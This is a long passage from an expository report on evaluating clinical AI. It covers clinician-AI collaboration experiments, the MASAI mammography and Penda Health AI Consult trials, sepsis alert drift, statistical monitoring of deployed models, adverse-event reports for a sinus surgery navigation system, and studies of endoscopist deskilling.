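There is less evidence on the effect of showing a confidence level. In the Johns Hopkins experiment, every piece of advice came with a confidence between 65% and 94%. The researchers picked the number at random, so the experiment could test whether physicians respond to such numbers, but not whether the numbers help them find errors. The stated confidence had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnoses, but it did affect which explanations helped when the advice was right. Boxes were better than comparison images for radiologists only when the stated confidence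 was low, and for other physicians only when it was high, so a display that suits one department may not suit another.

### Why a clinician with AI can do worse than AI alone

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 with their usual resources or the usual resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, yet the physicians who could use it gained almost nothing. GPT-4 alone also did better than every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

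The result of combining a clinician with a model depends on two rates. Let a be the model's accuracy, s the share of its right outputs that the clinician changes to wrong ones, and r the share of its wrong outputs that the clinician puts right. Then

combined accuracy = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × r

The combination is more accurate than the model alone only if the clinician rescues more cases than they spoil:

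(1 − a) × r > a × s

Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases and a clinician wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers, or 4.5 cases. The clinician must then correct at least 4.5 of the model's ten errors to be as accurate as the model alone. If the model is right in 97 cases, the clinician wrongly overrides 4.85 and cannot match the model's accuracy, because there are only three errors to correct.

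The mammogram experiment shows how hard this can be. The suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. At the accuracy rates in the first table, inexperienced readers would score about 62% on this mix of right and wrong suggestions, and very experienced readers about 71%. Only the very experienced readers would do better than someone who copied every suggestion, and they would do only slightly better.

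Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, which could have raised their accuracy by up to 14 points. They lost only 5 to 7 points by rejecting correct diagnoses. They were still less accurate than GPT-4 alone, so roughly half or more of their replacements for its wrong diagnoses must also have been wrong.

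Another cause is that clinicians weigh advice badly. In 2023 the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues reported an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based largely on the same X-ray. Suppose a disease has a 50% prior probability, and the radiologist and the model each put it at 80% after their assessments. The combined probability would be 94% if they had used separate evidence, but still 80% if both had relied on the same feature of the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that it would usually be better to give each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

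Clinicians can therefore trust a model too little on some cases and too much on others. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithms even after being told that they are more accurate, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical would reduce errors from trusting the model too much but increase errors from trusting it too little, so they need a way to tell which outputs to doubt.

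### Human review as a safeguard

Hospitals often rely on clinicians to catch a model's errors. Experiments suggest that clinicians catch some of these errors, but far fewer than they would have avoided without seeing the model's output. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw a wrong prediction. A hospital that uses clinicians' accuracy without AI to estimate how well their review protects patients will overestimate that protection.

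These results don't justify removing the clinician. The experiments mostly count all errors equally, and Spitzer and colleagues did not measure the harm that wrong diagnoses could cause. A reviewer who introduces several harmless errors but stops one lethal prescription may be worth having, even though average accuracy falls. The clinicians also could not examine the patient, and an examination is where a reviewer is most likely to find information the model lacks. The case for review is weakest when the clinician and the model see only the same image.

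Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, because participants who saw the advice first were more often "deferential", meaning that they misdiagnosed every case in which the advice was wrong. Among physicians given written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. But this is a poor measure of deference on such a hard task, because a physician with 11.5% accuracy would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time without any AI. The order of advice also made no difference to final accuracy in either of their groups.

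Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a view but had little effect afterwards. The two recommendations are compatible if early advice has more influence, good or bad. It would then make sense for clinicians to see the model's answer first when the model is much more accurate than they are, and to decide first when the hospital wants an independent check. If the first diagnosis is recorded, Xu and colleagues suggest, the software could also call for a second human opinion whenever its advice substantially changes the clinician's mind.

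### From experiments to the ward

In most of these experiments, the advice is wrong more often than a hospital would tolerate. It contained errors in half the cases in one arm of Qazi and colleagues' trial, 30% of the later mammograms and a quarter of the Johns Hopkins X-rays. The overall losses are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a model that errs in 2% of cases. How participants respond to each wrong output is more informative, but clinicians could respond better or worse in practice. Frequent errors may make participants more careful, whereas someone who has seen 200 correct outputs in a row may stop checking.

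The cases are artificial in other ways. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians worked through nine patients in an online survey that took about 20 minutes, and received a $50 gift card. With real patients, they might have tried harder or had less time to think. Physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment had to diagnose skin conditions from a photograph alone, without the patient's age or history.

In some experiments, it is also hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of a second look at the case. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on one day, first alone and then with AI help. They could not consult books or websites between the rounds, so the study compared AI help with memory alone rather than with the references a doctor would normally use.

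Written cases also supply the relevant facts in advance, so they cannot show how advice changes what a physician asks. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) came closer to practice by giving physicians spoken suggestions while they questioned a simulated patient. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reported a trial with real patients and found no sign in physicians' notes that the physicians had adopted the model's assessments wholesale.

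The most important limitation of these experiments is probably their short length, because clinicians may learn a model's weaknesses as they use it. In the 2025 experiment on withheld predictions, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice, but by only 2 points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance. Long use could equally make clinicians complacent or erode their skills, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot show which effect is stronger.

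The language models in these experiments are also old. Qazi, Spitzer, Xu, Goh and their colleagues all used versions of GPT-4, which current models far surpass. Better models will give wrong advice less often, but their remaining errors may be harder to spot. By the arithmetic above, a reviewer who changes even a few right answers to wrong ones will also find it harder to improve on a better model's results.

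## Trials in routine care

Researchers run trials in routine care to find out whether real patients do better when a model is used, which experiments with written cases cannot show. They randomly assign patients or clinicians to a group with the model or a group without it, and then follow the patients. Few makers of clinical models have run such trials.

### How rare trials are

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered prospective trial, which follows new patients instead of using stored records. Only three devices had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic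 accuracy. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

To match devices with trials, the researchers searched the FDA's public device summaries for trial registration numbers. They also searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for device names alongside words such as "mortality". This method can miss a trial whose number is not in the summary, which may happen when a university starts the trial after the device is cleared. However, the 34 trials they counted include four that they themselves class as retrospective, which slightly inflates the count.

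An earlier count, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered 691 devices cleared through 2023. It found only six randomised trials but 49 devices with prospective data, so 34 is probably too low for the larger group. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a formal clinical trial was reported for 8.6% of devices and no clinical testing for 22.8%.

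### Non-inferiority margins

Trial designers must decide in advance what result would be good enough. If a model is mainly meant to save work, they often choose a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin.

In breast screening, the usual measure is the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that come to light before the next round. Suppose ordinary screening leaves 2.0 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the margin is 20%. The new method passes if the trial excludes a rate above 2.4, which normally means that the whole 95% confidence interval must lie below 2.4. If a large trial finds a rate of 2.1, with an interval from 1.9 to 2.3, the method passes even though the estimate is slightly worse than ordinary screening. If a small trial finds 1.9, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.6, the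 method fails because the trial is too imprecise to exclude a rate above 2.4.

The investigators usually choose the margin. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening (*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*), Lång, Josefsson and colleagues set it at 20% after weighing radiologists' workload against interval cancers. At the rates the trial later found, that margin allowed about 19 extra interval cancers among the 53,000 women in the AI group, while the software saved about 48,000 readings. That is up to one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved. The women being screened might reject that trade-off even if a clinic short of radiologists accepted it.

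The margin also looks wide compared with the benefit of a second reader. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The margin was about 0.35 per 1,000, so AI-supported screening could have lost most of that benefit and still passed. It could even have lost the whole benefit, because some of the cancers that only a second reader finds would otherwise have been found at the next screening and not counted as interval cancers.

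A narrower margin makes a trial much larger. If two methods perform equally well, showing this to within 10% takes nearly four times as many women as showing it to within 20%, and MASAI already needed 100,000 women.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software could also mark suspicious areas on mammograms scoring 8 or more, but the radiologists were to look at these marks only after reading the image themselves.

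The researchers checked safety after 80,000 women had joined. They required the AI group's detection rate to exceed 3 cancers per 1,000 women, and it was 6.1. The requirement was lenient, because standard reading found 5.1 per 1,000, and a method that missed two in five of those cancers would still have met it.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the screening results for the whole trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, added the main outcome after at least two years of follow-up:

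| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software cut the number of readings by 44%, and AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore passed narrowly, and would have failed with a 15% margin. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the 12% difference could easily be due to chance.

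The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because finding harmless cancers raises it too. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the standard group, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening or never caused harm. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, argues that the extra detection reflects real benefit, since most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. AI-supported screening also found 16 aggressive triple-negative cancers, compared with 6 in the standard group. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. If the software is finding dangerous cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer advanced cancers at the next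 screening round.

The radiologists were told to recall women whose scores were in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false positives, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Clinicians in laboratory experiments often accept wrong advice, but these radiologists were mostly very experienced and knew that most flagged mammograms would turn out to be normal.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they type, but the clinicians still make every decision. A green mark means no concern, yellow means advice is available, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

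*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

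The raters saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more could appear to improve care. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, which are the hardest to tell apart from poor record-keeping. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the other patients said they were not feeling better. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

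*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each case. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the analysis.

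Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, with five fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to one more). The adjustment matters because some clinics supplied many more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. Comparing patients within each clinic is sensible, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment is weaker evidence than one visible in the raw counts.

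The trial therefore neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice.

### Why good advice changed so little

Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. But clinicians followed only 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and they ignored the rest. The reviewers considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

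An invented example shows how much it can matter whether clinicians act on warnings. Suppose treatment fails in 20 of every 1,000 patients, and better decisions could prevent ten of those failures. If the tool gives the right warning in nine of the ten and clinicians act on all of them, the failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.1%, close to what the trial could detect. If they act on a fifth of the warnings, it falls only to about 1.8%. Detecting that difference would take about 220,000 patients under the trial's planning assumptions.

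Penda had found in the 2025 study that clinicians needed encouragement to act on the tool's advice. In the first month, clinicians who saw red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as those who did not. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the group that did not see the alerts. The randomised trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so the tool might have a larger effect in a clinic that actively promotes it.

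Other causes probably contributed. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and others do badly for reasons outside the clinic. Penda already audited its clinicians, which left less room for improvement. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure.

Coaching would not help if the treatment didn't work, as in the ovarian cancer trial described earlier, where treating relapses sooner did not lengthen women's lives. Trials should therefore record what clinicians did with a model's outputs as well as what happened to patients. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a disappointing result came from bad outputs, clinicians who ignored good ones, or treatment that made no difference.

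### What trials cannot settle

**Rare events.** A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed it. Such cases may be the tool's greatest benefit, but they are too rare to affect the results of a trial this size. A trial this size can also miss rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues found no serious event caused by the tool among 4,693 patients, but the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,600, or about 250 patients across Penda's 400,000 visits a year. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions.

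**Later versions.** MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, but version 2.1 had been available for about a year when the trial's main result appeared in January 2026. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 stored Norwegian screenings. The new version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score was almost unchanged at about 45%, but 23 of the 200 interval cancers moved up to the top score and 24 dropped below it. Under MASAI's rules, those 24 women would have had one reader instead of two.

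The new version was better overall, so it would be odd to keep using the old one just because it had passed a trial. But the comparison used stored images, so it could not measure how radiologists would respond to the new scores. The new version also gave its top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled needlessly, compared with 25.2% for the old one, so it might lead to more false alarms. Penda's trial also tested a model that is now outdated, GPT-4o, so its results may not apply to newer models.

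The results of these trials may not carry over to other hospitals and clinics. MASAI used one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists at a single unit. The same version of Transpara gave its top score to 7.2% of mammograms in MASAI and 10.1% in the Norwegian data, so a Norwegian clinic that followed MASAI's rules would send a larger share to a second reader. The Norwegian women were 50 to 69, and the machines came from another maker. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there would be no second reading to save. Penda's clinics are private and urban, and Agweyu and colleagues think the tool tested there might help more in places with fewer resources.

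### Whether every system needs a trial

The Penda studies are a good argument for demanding trials. From the 2025 results, Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 visits a year. The later trial found no clear sign of the noticeable improvement in patients' health that many readers would have expected from that estimate.

Makers are also unlikely to run trials voluntarily. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, investors reward a company for clearance, and insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit. They propose three stages of testing:

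- before clearance, tests on stored data from varied groups of patients
- around the time of clearance, studies of at least 500 patients in working clinics
- after clearance, trials of at least 2,000 patients at several centres, with outcomes that matter to patients

A minimum of 2,000 patients is too low for many uses. At Penda's failure rate, a trial of that size would have about 20 failures in the group without the tool, and would usually fail to detect even a halving of the failure rate. The required size should depend on how common the outcome is and on the smallest difference that matters.

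But a large trial for every device is not realistic. Trials the size of MASAI for all 1,357 devices would need about 136 million participants. Trials are also less necessary when the link between accuracy and benefit is already clear. For example, software that measures bone age as well as a radiologist does, and faster, hardly needs a trial that follows children into adulthood. Other study designs can sometimes give similar answers. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies in which AI raised breast cancer detection by 17% and 18%. MASAI also found an increase, of 29%, though differences between the groups of women could have affected the non-randomised results.

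Waiting for proof can also mean giving up a probable benefit. AI Consult's model cost about $0.04 per patient, and antibiotic spending was about $0.15 per patient lower in the AI group. If the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, each failure avoided costs about $8 in model fees, excluding the cost of setting up and running the system. Net benefit favours the option with the best expected result, so on that basis Penda could reasonably keep the tool without statistical proof. The case would be much weaker for an expensive system or one that replaced a clinician.

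It seems reasonable to require a randomised trial when a model takes over work that protects patients, as Transpara did when it took over work from the second reader, or when it guides treatment and nobody knows whether acting on its outputs helps. For an update to a model that has already passed a trial, testing on stored cases followed by close monitoring is usually a better use of effort than another trial, unless the update changes what clinicians see or do.

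Software has also made some trials easier to run. In MASAI, the image archive assigned women to groups automatically, and only 172 of 106,106 declined to take part. Penda switched AI Consult on for some clinicians and off for others within the same record system. A hospital that plans to introduce a model gradually could choose at random which clinicians get it first, and so learn something about its effects that a simple before-and-after comparison would not show.

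## Records of systems already in use

A model may stay in use for years after its trial ends, while the patients, equipment and staff around it change. Hospitals then have to judge it from three kinds of records. Logs show the model's outputs and what clinicians did next. Adverse-event reports, which makers, hospitals and patients send to regulators, describe injuries and malfunctions. Before-and-after studies compare the months before a model was introduced with the months after. These records seldom prove what caused a problem or an improvement, because nobody assigned the model at random and other things usually changed too.

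*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had a sepsis alert system. Few such studies are randomised. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* counted 6 randomised trials among 36 studies, most of them of older alerts without machine learning. Hospitals that install an alert may also retrain staff, which could save lives by itself. An alert can also lower the recorded death rate without saving anyone. Suppose 14 of 100 sepsis patients die. The alert then leads staff to diagnose 20 milder cases they would have missed, and one of those patients dies, as would have happened anyway. The recorded death rate falls from 14% to 12.5% (15 of 120).

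### The alert that Michigan switched off

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model after nurses reported that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* and attribute them to the pandemic, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

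Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the sepsis model's alerts at Michigan and elsewhere. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case in each health system to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so they had 35% fewer patients, and those who remained were sicker. Even if the number of alerts had stayed the same, the share would have risen to 14%. The rest of the increase came from about 410 extra alerts a day, and some of the patients who triggered them may well have needed attention.

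The researchers did not measure accuracy, so their counts cannot show whether the model had become worse. Switching it off was still defensible because extra alerts take up nurses' time even when they are correct, and hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection.

### What drifts

Finlayson and colleagues list many less dramatic causes of drift. A city hospital that buys rural clinics gets different patients. A more sensitive blood test for heart damage changes what a detectable result means. When insurers pay more for sepsis than for other diagnoses, doctors record it more often, although patients are no sicker. Statins prevent heart attacks, so a model built before doctors prescribed them widely will predict too many. Even a routine update to the record software can redefine one of a model's inputs.

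*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on data from intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. At a 10% risk cutoff, for every 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had for the 2008 to 2010 patients. By the net benefit formula, this is equivalent to losing 1.8 correct alarms per 100 patients.

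### How a monitor works

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, built a monitor for a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks, and tried it on the stored records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. In outline, it works like this:

1. Keep a baseline sample of earlier patients.
2. Run the model on the baseline patients and on those from the latest 14 days. This reduces each patient's 91 inputs to the model's output.
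3. Test whether the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain.
4. Move the 14-day window forward by a day and repeat.

The monitor doesn't need records of who died, so it can give a warning immediately. It detected no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but with 14-day windows it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. It also detected a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and the model's AUC for patients with lung disease fell by 0.12 after such changes. But it raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to the more sensitive heart test, a change that Finlayson and colleagues say staff should check.

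An alarm like this shows that something changed, but accuracy may not have fallen. If a hospital opens a maternity ward, its patients' average age drops, but the model may predict as well as before for each patient. It is more dangerous when accuracy falls without an alarm. If a new drug halves the death rate among patients with the same test results, the inputs and outputs look normal while every predicted risk of death is twice what it should be. Dolin and colleagues, in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), therefore call for separate statistical tests for changed data and for worse performance. Testing for worse performance requires true outcomes, which are scarce after deployment.

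| What the monitor compares with the baseline | When the data arrive | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as ages, test results and missing values | At once | A new treatment that changes outcomes for similar patients |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | At once | Errors that leave that share unchanged |
| Outcomes, such as deaths or confirmed diagnoses | After days or years | Correct warnings that led to successful treatment |

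A daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will raise about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter test raises fewer but is slower to detect gradual drift. One remedy is a cumulative-sum chart, which *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes in several research projects. Suppose a model normally flags 10% of scans. Each week the software adds any excess above 11% to a running total and raises an alarm when the total reaches 5 percentage points. A steady rate of 12% triggers this alarm after five weeks but would never exceed a simple limit of 15%.

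Retesting a model is a sensible response to an alarm. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital imaging platform that switches a model to silent mode when a limit is breached. The model keeps running, but clinicians don't see its outputs while staff revalidate it. If the problem persists, staff roll the model back.

For language models, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) argues that user complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough. Hospitals may also monitor a system without checking the quality of its output. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites a project that monitored note-writing software across 8,527 visits. The project tracked documentation time and clinicians' burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

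### Correct warnings that count as false

Outcomes seem the obvious thing to monitor, but a useful model changes them. Take the alert from the decision theory example, which flags 200 of 1,000 patients, including 35 of the 50 who would otherwise have the event. Suppose that prompt treatment prevents the event in 20 of those 35:

| | If nobody had acted | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have the event | 50 | 30 |
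| Flags that count as correct | 35 | 15 |
| Positive predictive value | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 50% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | +0.017 | −0.006 |

The records make the alert look worse than having no alert, although it spared 20 patients, and this distortion grows as the treatment becomes more effective. Retraining the model on these records could be harmful, because it would learn that such patients are at low risk, much as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma.

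Records can also make a model look better than it is if its predictions partly reflect what doctors already suspect, as the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests Epic's sepsis predictions do.

A hospital can reduce the first problem by judging a flag on whether tests found an infection rather than whether the patient went on to develop sepsis. A silent run before launch avoids the problem because nobody acts on the outputs, but it covers only patients seen during the run. Withholding alerts at random from a few patients would keep the comparison going, though this is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives.

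### How many cases a hospital must review

Another approach is to have clinicians review a random sample of outputs. If serious errors are rare, this takes a surprisingly large sample. As with the error limits for selective prediction, a hospital needs about 300 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

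0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. In general, the upper limit after n cases without an error is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. At a hospital that uses the model on 100,000 patients a year, a clean review of 300 is compatible with nearly 1,000 errors a year.

Detecting that a model has become worse takes even more work. If the usual error rate is 1% and a hospital reviews 1,000 cases, it should expect about ten errors, and would see 16 or more by chance only about 5% of the time. If the true rate doubles to 2%, the hospital has an 84% chance of seeing at least 16. At 50 cases a month, reviewing 1,000 would take 20 months. Ten such hospitals could pool their cases and reach 1,000 in two months, but the combined error rate could hide a fault at only one of them. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* also warns that separate data systems hinder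 monitoring across organisations.

### Injury reports from sinus surgery

Anyone who notices harm can file an adverse-event report, so these reports don't depend on sampling. Reuters examined them in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The article's main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine-learning software to the system to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points.

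In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

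Reports rose from fewer than three a year to roughly 25. But they don't include the total number of operations, and if surgeons used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would be about the same. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and publicity may prompt more. The reports also can't establish whether a problem came from the new software, the older tracking system or the surgeon's decisions.

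Both stroke patients sued. One suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology before adding it. Even if true, how much this matters depends on what the 80% measured. Mislabelling a structure on a planning scan, where the surgeon can correct it, is much less dangerous than misplacing an instrument next to the carotid artery.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection and that the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong. Integra is right that the reports don't establish a cause, but they don't rule out the software either. The same surgeon operated on both patients who sued, so their cases are weak evidence of how the system performs for other surgeons.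 The positions the system displayed during each operation and the injury rates for each software version would be better evidence. A court order keeps some of the evidence in the lawsuits confidential.

Reuters also found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. Only 115 mention software, algorithms or programming. In at least 16, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had allegedly missed abnormal rhythms. Medtronic says it reviewed all 16 and found one real miss, but it was judging its own product. Unreported errors probably outnumber reports that don't reflect a real error, because nobody files a report about a tumour that both the software and the doctor missed.

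Recalls are stronger evidence of a fault than reports are. Researchers cited by Reuters linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

### Whether doctors lose skill

A model can also affect patients when it is switched off, if doctors have come to rely on it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without the software, the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth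 that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before its introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Critics offered other explanations for the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani suggests that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more, because the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for workload or for how long doctors spent looking.

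The study's data give another reason for caution. In the later months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% without it in the earlier months. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the patients or the pace of work had changed, or the doctors had become less watchful even when using the software. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, which matter most for preventing cancer, was almost the same in both periods.

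Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with such software. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
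| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill among experienced doctors, since its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. It also isn't directly comparable with the Polish study, whose doctors were still using the software on other days. The Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any complacency might have worn off. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year Japanese study that found no decline either, though doctors may have improved with practice over so long a period.

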